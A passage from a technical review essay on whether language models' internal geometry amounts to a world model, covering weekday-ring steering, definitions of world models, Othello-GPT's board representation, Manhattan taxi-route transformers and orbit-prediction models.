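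*Spokes, not a Ring* tested an earlier layer, moving Llama's state around the weekday ring in equal steps at layer 2, on the token that names the day. The output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed rapidly between them, so the response looked like a staircase. At layer 28, the response was much smoother. The staircase also appeared with the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used.

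The study also measured how strongly a tiny push along the ring at layer 2 affects the state at a late layer. In Llama, the effect was 3.7 times as large at points between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Llama evidently maps most positions on an arc to one of the two nearest days, which suggests seven states with boundaries between them rather than a continuous range.

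Another experiment tested whether an arc could represent the time of day. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute. Moving it the same distance in a direction that separates "early" from "late" changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

Llama still uses its representation of the day to make the prediction, even though the points between days seem to have no meaning of their own. In the addition questions, replacing the early state for one day with the state for another produced the corresponding answer about 70 per cent of the time, up to layer 14. By layer 22 this no longer worked, presumably because the model had already passed the information to the last token. Steering at the last token had no effect until layer 18 and worked 83 per cent of the time by layer 31.

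The layers are hard to compare directly because the two experiments steer different quantities. In the addition questions, the early state represents the day in the question, while the late state represents the answer. The researchers also don't know what causes the flat regions around the days. Day names in the output account for part of the pattern, but a weaker form remained when the researchers excluded them. Results for weekdays may also not apply well to temperatures or ages, which have meaningful values between the named ones.

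Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama adds months, it represents the answer on the ring only after it has done the addition. Steering at layer 28 therefore changes a result the model has already computed. This can show that the last layers read the result from this region of activation space, but not that the ring helped produce it.

*Shape Happens* tests whether reasoning depends on the subspace that contains a curve. Adding noise to the subspace for concepts such as months and seasons reduced a model's accuracy from 81 to 45 per cent, while noise in a random subspace changed it by at most half a percentage point. This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace. By contrast, researchers could remove the uncertainty axis in Pythia-410M with almost no effect. But noise moves a state both along the curve and away from it, so the test would give the same result if the subspace contained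 separate points instead of a curve.

### Does the curve itself matter?

A missing control would help show whether the curve itself matters or only the points on it. Instead of a spline, the state could follow short straight lines from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and Wednesday to Thursday. This path also visits each day in order. On a ring of radius 1, it stays at least 0.90 from the centre, while the direct line from Monday to Thursday comes within 0.22. If the path of short lines produced equally natural predictions, the benefit would come from visiting the right states in the right order, and the curve between them would add nothing.

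The choice of concepts also favours the method. Each concept has an order or a map that the researchers knew beforehand, and the answer to each question is a value of that concept. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge both restrictions. They add that they studied only the next token in their language experiments, and that controlling intermediate steps of a computation would be more interesting than controlling its output.

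Soon after the paper appeared, the blogger deepmanifold criticized it more broadly in *Single Token Geometry 04*, arguing first that it doesn't define "manifold" precisely enough. When asked on X, Goodfire replied that manifolds are "surfaces that locally resemble Euclidean space". The blogger considers this correct but too weak, because it doesn't explain what produces the surface or why moving along it should be meaningful. The post also objects that the paper observes an isometry without explaining it mathematically, and that both curves are fits to recorded activations and outputs, not the underlying structure that produces those activations and outputs.

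The arcs between the weekdays support the last complaint. On the second, Wurgaft and colleagues do suggest a cause, that the structure of the concept shapes both geometries through the training data, but they say they didn't study it. The blogger instead proposes their own theory, Deep Manifold, in which both curves are traces of a computation constrained by "boundary conditions", but doesn't offer an experiment that would distinguish it from Goodfire's account.

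Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a low-dimensional approximation can be useful for steering. They don't claim that a true smooth manifold exists in the model, since their data consist of a few hundred distinct facts in clusters. The experiments support the claim about steering much better than the claim that the model computes by moving along the curve.

### When a straight line is enough

Goodfire accepts that linear steering works when a concept lies on a straight line in activation space. *PersonaManifold* (2026) compares straight paths between the personas a model can adopt with paths that follow the curved surface on which those personas lie. For some pairs, the straight path crosses a region that contains no observed personas, and the model behaves incoherently there. For others, the curved surface is nearly flat between them, so the two paths almost coincide. The ratio of the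 distance along the surface to the straight-line distance indicates which pairs would benefit from the curved path.

The size of the step also matters. From a point on a circle of radius 1, a straight step of 0.1 along the tangent ends only 0.005 outside the circle, while a step of 1 ends 0.41 outside it. This is consistent with *Why Steering Works* (2026), which measures separately how strongly steering favours a concept and how coherent and useful the text remains. Stronger steering favours the concept more but makes the text less coherent and useful, mainly when the state leaves the region of valid text. A small straight push may therefore achieve what a user wants without any map of the curve.

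Straight-line steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to a bent representation. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that a model's behaviour changes very quickly when the steering vector changes slightly in a few "sharp" directions. Steering along these directions alone tended to produce the opposite of the intended effect. Removing the sharp part hardly altered the vector (the cosine between the old and new versions was above 0.974), but the corrected vector beat the standard one in all 25 conditions with open-ended text. The corrected vector still steers in a straight line, so some of the trouble with linear steering must come from how researchers choose the vector.

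Linear steering also needs much less information. It requires only examples with and without the desired behaviour, whereas a spline needs labelled examples for a whole series of values, and someone must decide whether the series forms a loop. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a nonlinear method but acknowledges that the linear hypothesis has been "surprisingly robust for many tasks". Wurgaft and colleagues leave concepts such as refusal, flattery and persuasion for future work, although people have more reason to control these than weekdays. A spline for flattery would need an ordered set of values, which nobody has yet supplied.

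## What would make a manifold a world model?

Steering experiments can show that a curve in a model's activations affects its output, but not what the curve represents. We need to define "world model" before we can call the curve part of one, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term has no precise definition. Reinforcement learning, interpretability research and philosophy each supply part of a definition.

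### Definitions from three fields

In reinforcement learning, programs learn to act by trial and reward. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a large network to compress an agent's observations and predict how they would change. They also trained a small controller that used this network to choose actions. A world model in this sense has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function T(s, a), which gives the probability of each possible next state when an agent takes action a in state s. By applying T repeatedly, the agent can compare the consequences of several plans before it acts.

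*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) fits language models into this scheme. The state is the text so far, the only action is to add a token, and the transition function returns the text with that token added. Language models are then world models by definition. This answers the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who treats language models and world models as opposites, but it leaves open whether anything inside a language model corresponds to anything outside the text. A program that picks each word from a table of word pairs fits the definition equally well. Dubois concedes that the transition function is trivial, and the paper's evidence for richer models comes from activations, which aren't part of the definition.

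Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, base their definition on activations. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the input it gives rise to, and f₁(α(w)) the network's activations for that input. The network contains a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here φ gives a simplified description of the world, and g, usually a linear probe, reads the same description out of the activations. If g could be any function, it might compute the description itself, and we would wrongly credit the network. In a 2017 network that predicted Amazon reviews one character at a time, the activity of a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, so it served as a model of the writer's sentiment.

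Three more conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function can read the description straight from the input. It is "emergent" if no such function can read it from the output, which excludes a network trained to rate sentiment, since that network has to represent sentiment. It is "causal" if changing it produces a matching change in some aspect of the output. For example, a network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed its sentiment neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The definition covers states and leaves the effects of actions to future work.

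Philosophers have debated a similar question about brains. On one popular view, an internal structure represents something if the relations between its parts mirror relations in the thing. Nicholas Shea argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that such correspondences are too easy to find, so the system must also use the correspondence for the structure to count as a representation. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) borrows Shea's example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Their colours might happen to mirror some relation in the environment, but they don't represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons.

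Williams counts internal relations as used when later processing responds to them and the system's success depends on how well they match the outside structure. Distances between states of a frog's brain could by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. Williams's standard is stricter than that of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. Artiga (2026) examines the view that a structural representation differs in kind from a detector, and on that view a single sentiment neuron looks more like a detector.

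### Four tests

Together, these definitions suggest four tests for a manifold or any other internal structure:

1. States: researchers can read the states of some domain from the activations more easily than from the raw input.
2. Transitions: the network computes how those states change.
3. Use: changing the represented state changes the prediction to fit.
4. Target: the structure that explains the network's success is in the world and not merely in the text.

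The fourth test is the hardest because text reflects the world. A map of colours in a model's activations may match human colour perception only because people use the words for similar colours in similar contexts. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" would then be false but still the most likely answer in text, so it would count as a success for a model trained only to predict text. If people then train the model on their ratings of its honesty and helpfulness, success also requires a true answer, so training favours tracking the world more strongly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training on prediction alone may be enough in limited domains.

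Williams also proposes an experiment. Text may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Chen and colleagues did half of this in 2023. They pushed two models' activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the right country. But they didn't make the corresponding change for word statistics. Williams also objects that Chen and colleagues scored the models' answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text.

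### A board that the network never saw

The best-studied candidate for a learned world model is Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of the squares played, with no board, colours or rules.

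The network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, which removed a quarter of all possible games.

Linear probes read the board poorly, misclassifying more than 20 per cent of squares, compared with about 27 per cent when applied to an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, cut the error to 1.7 per cent on the trained network but barely reduced it on the untrained one. The researchers then altered the activations until this probe classified one disc as the other colour. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could lead to that board.

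Othello-GPT's representation of the board seemed nonlinear until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed for whose disc was on each square instead of its colour. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The direction for "mine" therefore stands for black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe for black fails. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

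Changing the network's representation of the board also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, then counted the moves the network wrongly included or left out for the altered board. The network averaged 2.72 errors without the added direction and 0.10 with it, about as good as the earlier method's 0.12.

High accuracy can still mislead, because some of the board follows directly from the list of moves. A played square stays occupied, so the network needs to work out the flips only to get the colours right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a board on which discs never change colour. That board matched the real one better than the linear black-and-white probe did, so the probe provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered 92 per cent of the information that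 the flips add.

Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also represents flips, with a direction for "this disc has just flipped". When they subtracted that direction for one disc, the model's predictions shifted most of the way towards the moves that would have been legal without the flip. This is evidence for the second test as well as the first, because flips are changes that a move makes.

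### One algorithm or many local rules?

From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can first read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has shortcuts, which work well when few squares are empty. But changing the represented board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as intended, so the model still uses its board representation then.

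In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found that the network uses rules that each apply to only a few squares. One rule is that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is wrong in some positions, and later layers correct it. To study how the network predicts moves, the researchers counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Individual neurons in three of the layers detected 75 per cent of these patterns almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess is that the network works entirely by such rules, although they can't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

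A commenter on their post doubted that a transformer of this size could do anything much neater. Which discs a move flips depends on who owned them before, and that depends on earlier flips. But a layer can use only what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, so a network with eight layers can't update a complete board 60 times in a row, as a person would.

The local rules don't count against the first and third tests, because a network can represent the board and use that representation regardless of how it computes the board. They matter more for transitions, because separate rules can be right in nearly all positions and still fail in rare ones, whereas a general rule for trapping discs would apply anywhere on the board.

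Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on the same games. After training on the full set of random games, the models made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time when predicting one move, but their error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when producing two moves at a time. Two separate one-move predictions would give an error rate of at most about 0.2 per cent, so looking ahead seems to be harder for these models than continuing a given game.

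Yuan and Søgaard also found that different models' activations matched closely after a suitable linear map, which they consider stronger evidence than probes. But models trained on the same games could also match because they learned the same statistics about moves.

The choice of training games matters too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. That version must therefore be using something besides the board. The version trained on random games doesn't have this fault. Cao and colleagues found that it gave illegal moves little total probability, though the total rose to 7.1 per cent near the end of the game.

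Similar networks for chess do worse on the third test. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) finds that probes can read the board from its chess models, but the directions the probe uses are almost perpendicular to those that affect the predicted move. Changing the board that the probe reads was also a poor way to make the models play illegal moves. Similar probe results can therefore come with a strong causal link in one game and a weak one in another.

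### Two predictions that failed

In 2026 a researcher tested when the Othello result generalises, using small transformers trained on seven kinds of sequence, including Bach's music, city routes and aircraft flights. The researcher hypothesised that a network represents a feature if and only if it needs that feature to predict the next token, and for two of the seven kinds, published numerical predictions before training the networks.

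One of these domains was paths through 64-cell mazes. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, not on where the path began. The researcher therefore predicted that, late in the path, a probe for the starting cell would be at most 10 percentage points more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one. The difference was 15 points, with 20 per cent accuracy on the trained network and 5 per cent on the untrained one.

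The researcher then allowed for a second cause, that attention may copy input features such as the starting cell forward whether or not the network needs them. Under the revised hypothesis, a probe on a network trained on web server logs should be able to read the size of the first response in a session, but not a running count of large responses, which the network would have to compute. The probe could read the first response's size, as predicted, but it could also read the running count, scoring 22 points better on the trained network even after a control for position in the session.

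These results show how hard it is to infer from a successful probe which features a network needs for prediction. They don't prove that networks compute useless features. The count could help with prediction, since a session with many large responses so far may be more likely to have another.

The city routes illustrate the fourth test. Probes could read a vehicle's map position from the activations, and replacing those activations with ones from another route changed the predictions. But most of that effect was already present in the token embeddings, before the first layer. The embeddings apparently encoded which places occur together in the routes, so the layers had little left to compute.

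### Five candidates

The table applies the four tests to structures from this and earlier sections.

| Structure | States | Transitions | Use in prediction | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday circle | Yes, seven | Computed elsewhere | Yes, for the seven days | Unclear |
| Character count | Yes | Yes | Yes | The text itself |
| Belief about a hidden process | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some experiments | The process, but not uniquely |
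| Emotional course of a story | Partly | Untested | Shown only for ratings | Unclear |
| Othello board | Yes | Yes, mostly by local rules | Yes | The board |

The calendar is an unusual target because it is a convention that people maintain largely through words. The order of the days in text hardly ever differs from their order in the world, so an experiment like the one Williams proposes would have few mismatches to test.

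The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku does fairly well on transitions, because the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the word it is about to write. It therefore takes account of an action's result before taking the action. This is close to a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense, although the world it models is the page.

Whether the geometry of beliefs about a hidden process is emergent, by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, depends on the process. It isn't emergent in Mess3, where the belief is a linear function of the next-token probabilities, but it can be in processes such as RRXOR. The target is never unique, because other processes could generate the same text.

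The evidence on stories is the weakest. Steering changed the model's ratings, but nobody has shown that it changes how the model continues the story, whereas fixing the sentiment neuron's value did change the reviews. Nor has anyone tested whether the model has rules for how one mood follows another. The mood of an invented story also exists only in the text and in its readers' reactions.

Othello-GPT is the strongest case for a world model. The legal moves depend on the board, which never appears in the input. When researchers changed the network's internal representation of the board to a position that no game could reach, its predictions followed the changed board. Statistics about common sequences of moves can't easily explain that, because the training games contained no such positions. But the "world" is only an abstract game, and the list of moves fully determines the state of the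 board.

### Why a curve is neither necessary nor sufficient

The strongest candidate for a world model is Othello-GPT's representation of the board, which uses straight directions for each square. A square is empty, mine or yours, with nothing in between for a curve to pass through. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found in *World Modeling in Transformers* that a transformer trained on Manhattan taxi rides likewise has thousands of separate directions for intersections. A defender of the manifold account could reply that a set of separate points is, mathematically, a manifold of dimension zero. But nothing can move along such a manifold, so this reply would give up the claim that models predict text by moving along one.

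A curve isn't enough for a world model either. Word-embedding models arrange the months in a ring from word counts alone, but they have no current state that could move from March to April. The ring passes the first section's test for shape, but it would need a further mechanism to pass the tests for transitions or use.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg raise the same doubt about maps of places and dates in language models. Simple linear methods can extract rough versions of geography and social relations from word counts, so a map in a model's activations may already have been in the data. If so, it isn't a learned world model by their standard. Resolving this doubt for the curve of release dates in Llama 2-7B would require a comparison with word counts.

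Curves are still a natural way to represent quantities that vary smoothly. In Goodfire's car network, the curve of positions helps with the first and third tests but can't pass the second by itself.

### What a belief adds to a model of the world

Belief states complicate the comparison, because in one respect they contain more than a model of the world. They also reflect how an observer comes to know the world. Take the earlier process with two hidden states, which stays in the same state with probability 0.9. Suppose that three observers watch it through different channels:

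| Chance of the token A in state 1 and state 2 | Long-run beliefs in state 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Only 0.9 and 0.1 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | The whole interval from 0.134 to 0.851 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Only 0.5 |

The hidden states and their transitions are the same in all three cases, but the beliefs form two points, an interval and a single point because the tokens reveal different amounts about the state. A network that updates its beliefs correctly must therefore have learned how the states change and how the tokens depend on them. An agent would need to know the second to judge, for example, whether to look again before acting.

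A single belief doesn't contain all of that. For example, 0.682 doesn't give the chance of a switch or of an A. Those chances are part of the rule that turns one belief into the next, and the arrangement of many beliefs only reflects that rule. So finding the arrangement in a network's activations is evidence about the rule, but an experimenter still has to show how the network carries it out.

There is also no difference between a belief and a model of the world when an observer can always work out the state. In Othello the moves determine the board exactly, so an ideal observer always assigns probability 1 to a single board. Experiments on Othello-GPT therefore can't show whether a transformer that tracks a board would also track its own uncertainty about it. To test this, researchers would need a game in which the network sees only some of the moves.

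## Why can a model with a faithful internal map still go wrong?

Othello-GPT almost always predicts legal moves, so its behaviour and its internal board support the same conclusion. The two kinds of evidence conflict for transformers trained on Manhattan taxi routes. The routes they generate seem to come from a badly garbled street map, yet one of these transformers contains an accurate map.

### Testing a map from the outside

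In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained separate transformers on shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" and "NW", followed by an end marker. The transformers never received coordinates or a list of streets.

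The models did well on the usual tests. Their top choice for the next move was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and linear probes identified the current intersection in 91 to 99 per cent of cases. Between new pairs of places, 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible.

A legal next move can be weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a move is legal on one and illegal on the other.

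A deterministic finite automaton can describe the taxi's legal routes. It has a finite set of states and a rule that, for each state and token, either gives the next state or rejects the token. Here, each state is a current intersection together with a destination. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states, some sequence of tokens is legal from one and illegal from the other. Even the shortest such sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference between the two states.

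The researchers derived two tests from this. The compression test uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The model should accept the same continuations after both routes, where accepting a continuation means giving each of its tokens a probability above 1 per cent. The distinction test uses routes that lead to different states, and looks at continuations that are allowed after one route but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct for the real city, and recall is the share of the real city's distinguishing continuations that the model reproduces.

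| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model separated different states almost perfectly, but about half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently. Large language models had similar trouble with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures how often a model treats different routes to the same state alike.

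The weakness appeared when the researchers forced the models to take detours. Replacing 1 per cent of the shortest-path model's moves with random legal ones cut its share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent cut it to 8 per cent. When random legal moves replaced three-quarters of the random-walk model's moves, 74 per cent of its routes were still valid. That fell to 51 per cent when each replacement was the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability.

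Finally, the researchers reconstructed a map from 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't fit the real streets. Some streets on the resulting map were labelled north-west but ran east, and others would have to pass over neighbouring streets. Random errors alone didn't explain this, because a map reconstructed from correct routes corrupted at the model's error rate was much closer to the real one. The researchers concluded that the model's internal map was incoherent.

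### Looking for the map inside

Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the same random-walk model, which has 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging its activations and subtracting the overall average. At layer 18, comparing new activations with these averages identified 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

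To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers changed the taxi's encoded position. They chose pairs of intersections one move away from the same destination, with a different move needed from each. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction at layer 11 and added the other's. The model then made the correct move for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 per cent of cases when the researchers used directions for random intersections.

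To have a map, the model must represent which streets connect places as well as the places themselves. In a steering test, the researchers inserted an intersection's direction, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most at the next token. It was the correct intersection for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets. In a separate test, linear probes used ordinary activations to predict where each possible move would lead. They were right 89.2 per cent of the time for moves from intersections excluded from their training. The steering result is better evidence that the network itself computes the transition.

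Reaching a destination takes more than legal moves. The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. They used average activations for 16 ranges of bearing to define the plane of this circle, then read the bearing on new rides with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the angle on the circle, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction, again with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

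Of these structures, only the compass closely resembles what the manifold account describes. Bearings vary continuously, and changing the angle that represents the taxi's bearing makes the taxi turn, whereas the intersections are separate points. A linear map can recover latitude and longitude from the directions that represent the intersections with an R² of 0.988, but the researchers didn't show that the model uses this layout. Among intersections with the same legal moves, the pairs closest together in Manhattan had an average cosine of 0.29, and the pairs farthest apart had 0.21. If the model represented the city as a smooth surface, distance should affect the cosine much more.

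### How crowding leads to wrong turns

The 4,516 intersection directions that the researchers could measure overlap heavily, with 90 per cent of their variance in 244 dimensions. This superposition causes interference. On average, an intersection's direction is 48 degrees from the closest other direction (a cosine of 0.67), so whenever the taxi's true intersection is active, the intersection with that closest direction is partly active too.

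A rough calculation shows how the model can mistake its location. Suppose the activation has a component of 360 along the true intersection's direction, and noise typically adds 56 along any other. These are the median values for brief mistakes from which the model recovers. The neighbour with a cosine of 0.67 starts at 241, so noise must add another 119 for it to overtake the true intersection. An unrelated intersection starts near zero, so noise must add 360. If the noise were independent and normally distributed, the largest of about 4,500 values would be around 200, so an unrelated intersection would almost never overtake the true one. But if the true signal drops to 171, the median in the worst kind of failure, noise of 200 is enough for an unrelated intersection to overtake it.

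Most mistakes are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions in the model, an arrangement Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups, each with its own set of legal moves. For 91 per cent of intersections, the direction was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. If the model confuses two intersections that both allow only north and south, its next move will be legal either way.

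The model can then recover, because it computes its location largely from the positions encoded at recent tokens. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the positions encoded at all earlier tokens cut the accuracy of the position readout from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Erasing all but the last six cut it only to 91.7 per cent.

The grouping probably begins as a quick way to improve predictions. When the researchers tracked a smaller model during training, they found that after 5,000 of 300,000 updates they could read the full set of legal moves for 99 per cent of intersections, but could reliably identify only 40 per cent of the intersections themselves. The model later learned to tell places apart within each group, and the groups largely remained. They may persist partly because they limit the effects of errors, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

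Serious mistakes are concentrated on long rides that are still far from their destination. The test rides used to reconstruct the map were much harder than those in training, with a median distance of 32 moves between origin and destination instead of 9. States with at least 60 moves made and 20 still to go accounted for 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of the test rides, but 57 per cent of the illegal moves happened there. An illegal move occurred in 8.5 per cent of test rides. An error rate of 0.15 per cent per move would produce about that many over 60 moves, so a model can get nearly every move right and still produce a noticeable number of bad routes.

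The low compression score can also be explained by the many chances for error in long continuations. In all 146 pairs of routes tested, the model had located both routes at their shared intersection, and the 94 pairs that failed did so later, in the continuations. In this version of the test, a pair passes only if the model gives every token in 30 continuations a high enough probability. With a distant destination, each continuation has about 85 moves, so a pair has about 2,550 chances to fail. If one token in 2,550 failed at random, 63 per cent of pairs would fail. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, from at most 4 moves away to at least 61, the score dropped from 0.98 to 0.17.

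### What a better position signal repairs

If interference is to blame, strengthening the model's representation of the true position should help. The researchers added the direction for the correct intersection at layer 11 after every move. The share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, removing about two-thirds of the failures. The edit helped less on the other measures. Success with adversarial detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, about a quarter of the possible improvement, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, about a third. Some detour failures are rides that stop in the wrong place, and a stronger representation of the current position may not prevent those.

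The reanalysis refutes the claim that this model's internal map is incoherent, but the model is still unreliable. In the repair experiment, the researchers supplied the true position, which the model normally has to work out itself. An accurate internal map doesn't help a passenger if the model gives directions along a street that doesn't exist. Vafa and colleagues also used a behavioural definition, under which a model recovers the map if it accepts exactly the routes that the streets allow. The random-walk model still fails by that definition. The dispute is partly about whether "world model" should refer to the stored structure or to everything needed to use it.

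For the models trained on shortest paths, the original conclusion largely holds. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in one model and 17.1 per cent in the other, and their street probes were right 23.5 and 12.2 per cent of the time. Yet both models had working goal compasses, with errors of 26 and 23 degrees. A shortest route usually heads towards its destination, so knowing that direction and some local detail may be enough to predict most of the route. Random walks take many different routes through each neighbourhood, so learning how the streets connect is more useful for predicting them.

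The shortest-path model also shows how a probe can make a representation look better than it is. A trained probe read the taxi's position correctly 92.3 per cent of the time, while the simple averages did so 53.9 per cent of the time. But when the researchers used the probe's directions to move the taxi, they succeeded in only 20.5 per cent of cases, compared with 35.5 per cent for the averages.

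### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

The taxi models made mistakes on the task they had learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a different failure, in which a model predicts very well but doesn't apply what it has learned to a related task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

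Kepler could also predict orbits by treating them as ellipses, but Newton explained them with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. To see which approach the transformer's resembled, the researchers trained it further to output the force on each planet. Its force predictions for our solar system were poor. They then repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and analyzed the transformer's outputs with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Each of five samples gave a different formula. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law every time from the outputs of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

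In a test on Othello, the same study gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few examples, and checked whether two games that led to the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71. Networks that had to reproduce the whole board often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the right one. Vafa and colleagues infer that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. The taxi model groups intersections in the same way and still represents each one separately, so such grouping doesn't prove that a network lacks the full state. But the poor scores on new labels show that having a board representation doesn't ensure that further training will use it.

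The taxi analysis explains how interference can disrupt the use of a good map in unusual conditions. It doesn't explain the orbit finding, because that model failed to apply what it had learned even though its predictions were excellent. Explaining that failure requires a separate look at how transformers represent orbits.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the input. The orbit model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated starting vector, so it had to learn from data which bins were next to each other, and it did so imperfectly. The best linear readout of position from the trained vectors had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. A network can't compute a force that depends on distance without accurate distances, although the model might have stored better ones in a nonlinear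 form.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, for a single planet, and added noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to tolerate their own errors. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 but the force with only about 0.9. With a context of two positions the pattern reversed, and the R² for the force was 0.999. Newton's laws explain why. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

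r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a(t) is the acceleration that gravity causes. A network that sees only two positions has to work out a(t) to predict well, while one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and continue it. The long-context networks also predicted more accurately.

An orbit model without forces can thus still be coherent, and closer to Kepler's model than to Newton's. But these results come from linear probes in a simplified system, where the planet's position alone determines the force. They show that a transformer can represent the force, but not that it would use that representation on a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

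### Training a model to predict its own next state

A context of two positions is enough to predict a planet's motion, but language often depends on words from much earlier. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the long context and changes what the model has to predict.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a compact state. If every text consists of a random letter, ten dashes and the same letter again, the model can predict the dashes without representing the letter as it does so, because attention can fetch the letter when it is needed. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that for some distributions of text, a next-token predictor's final activation need not be a belief state. The theorem covers only that activation, so it doesn't rule out the hypothesis of Shai and colleagues that the full belief is present somewhere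 across the layers.

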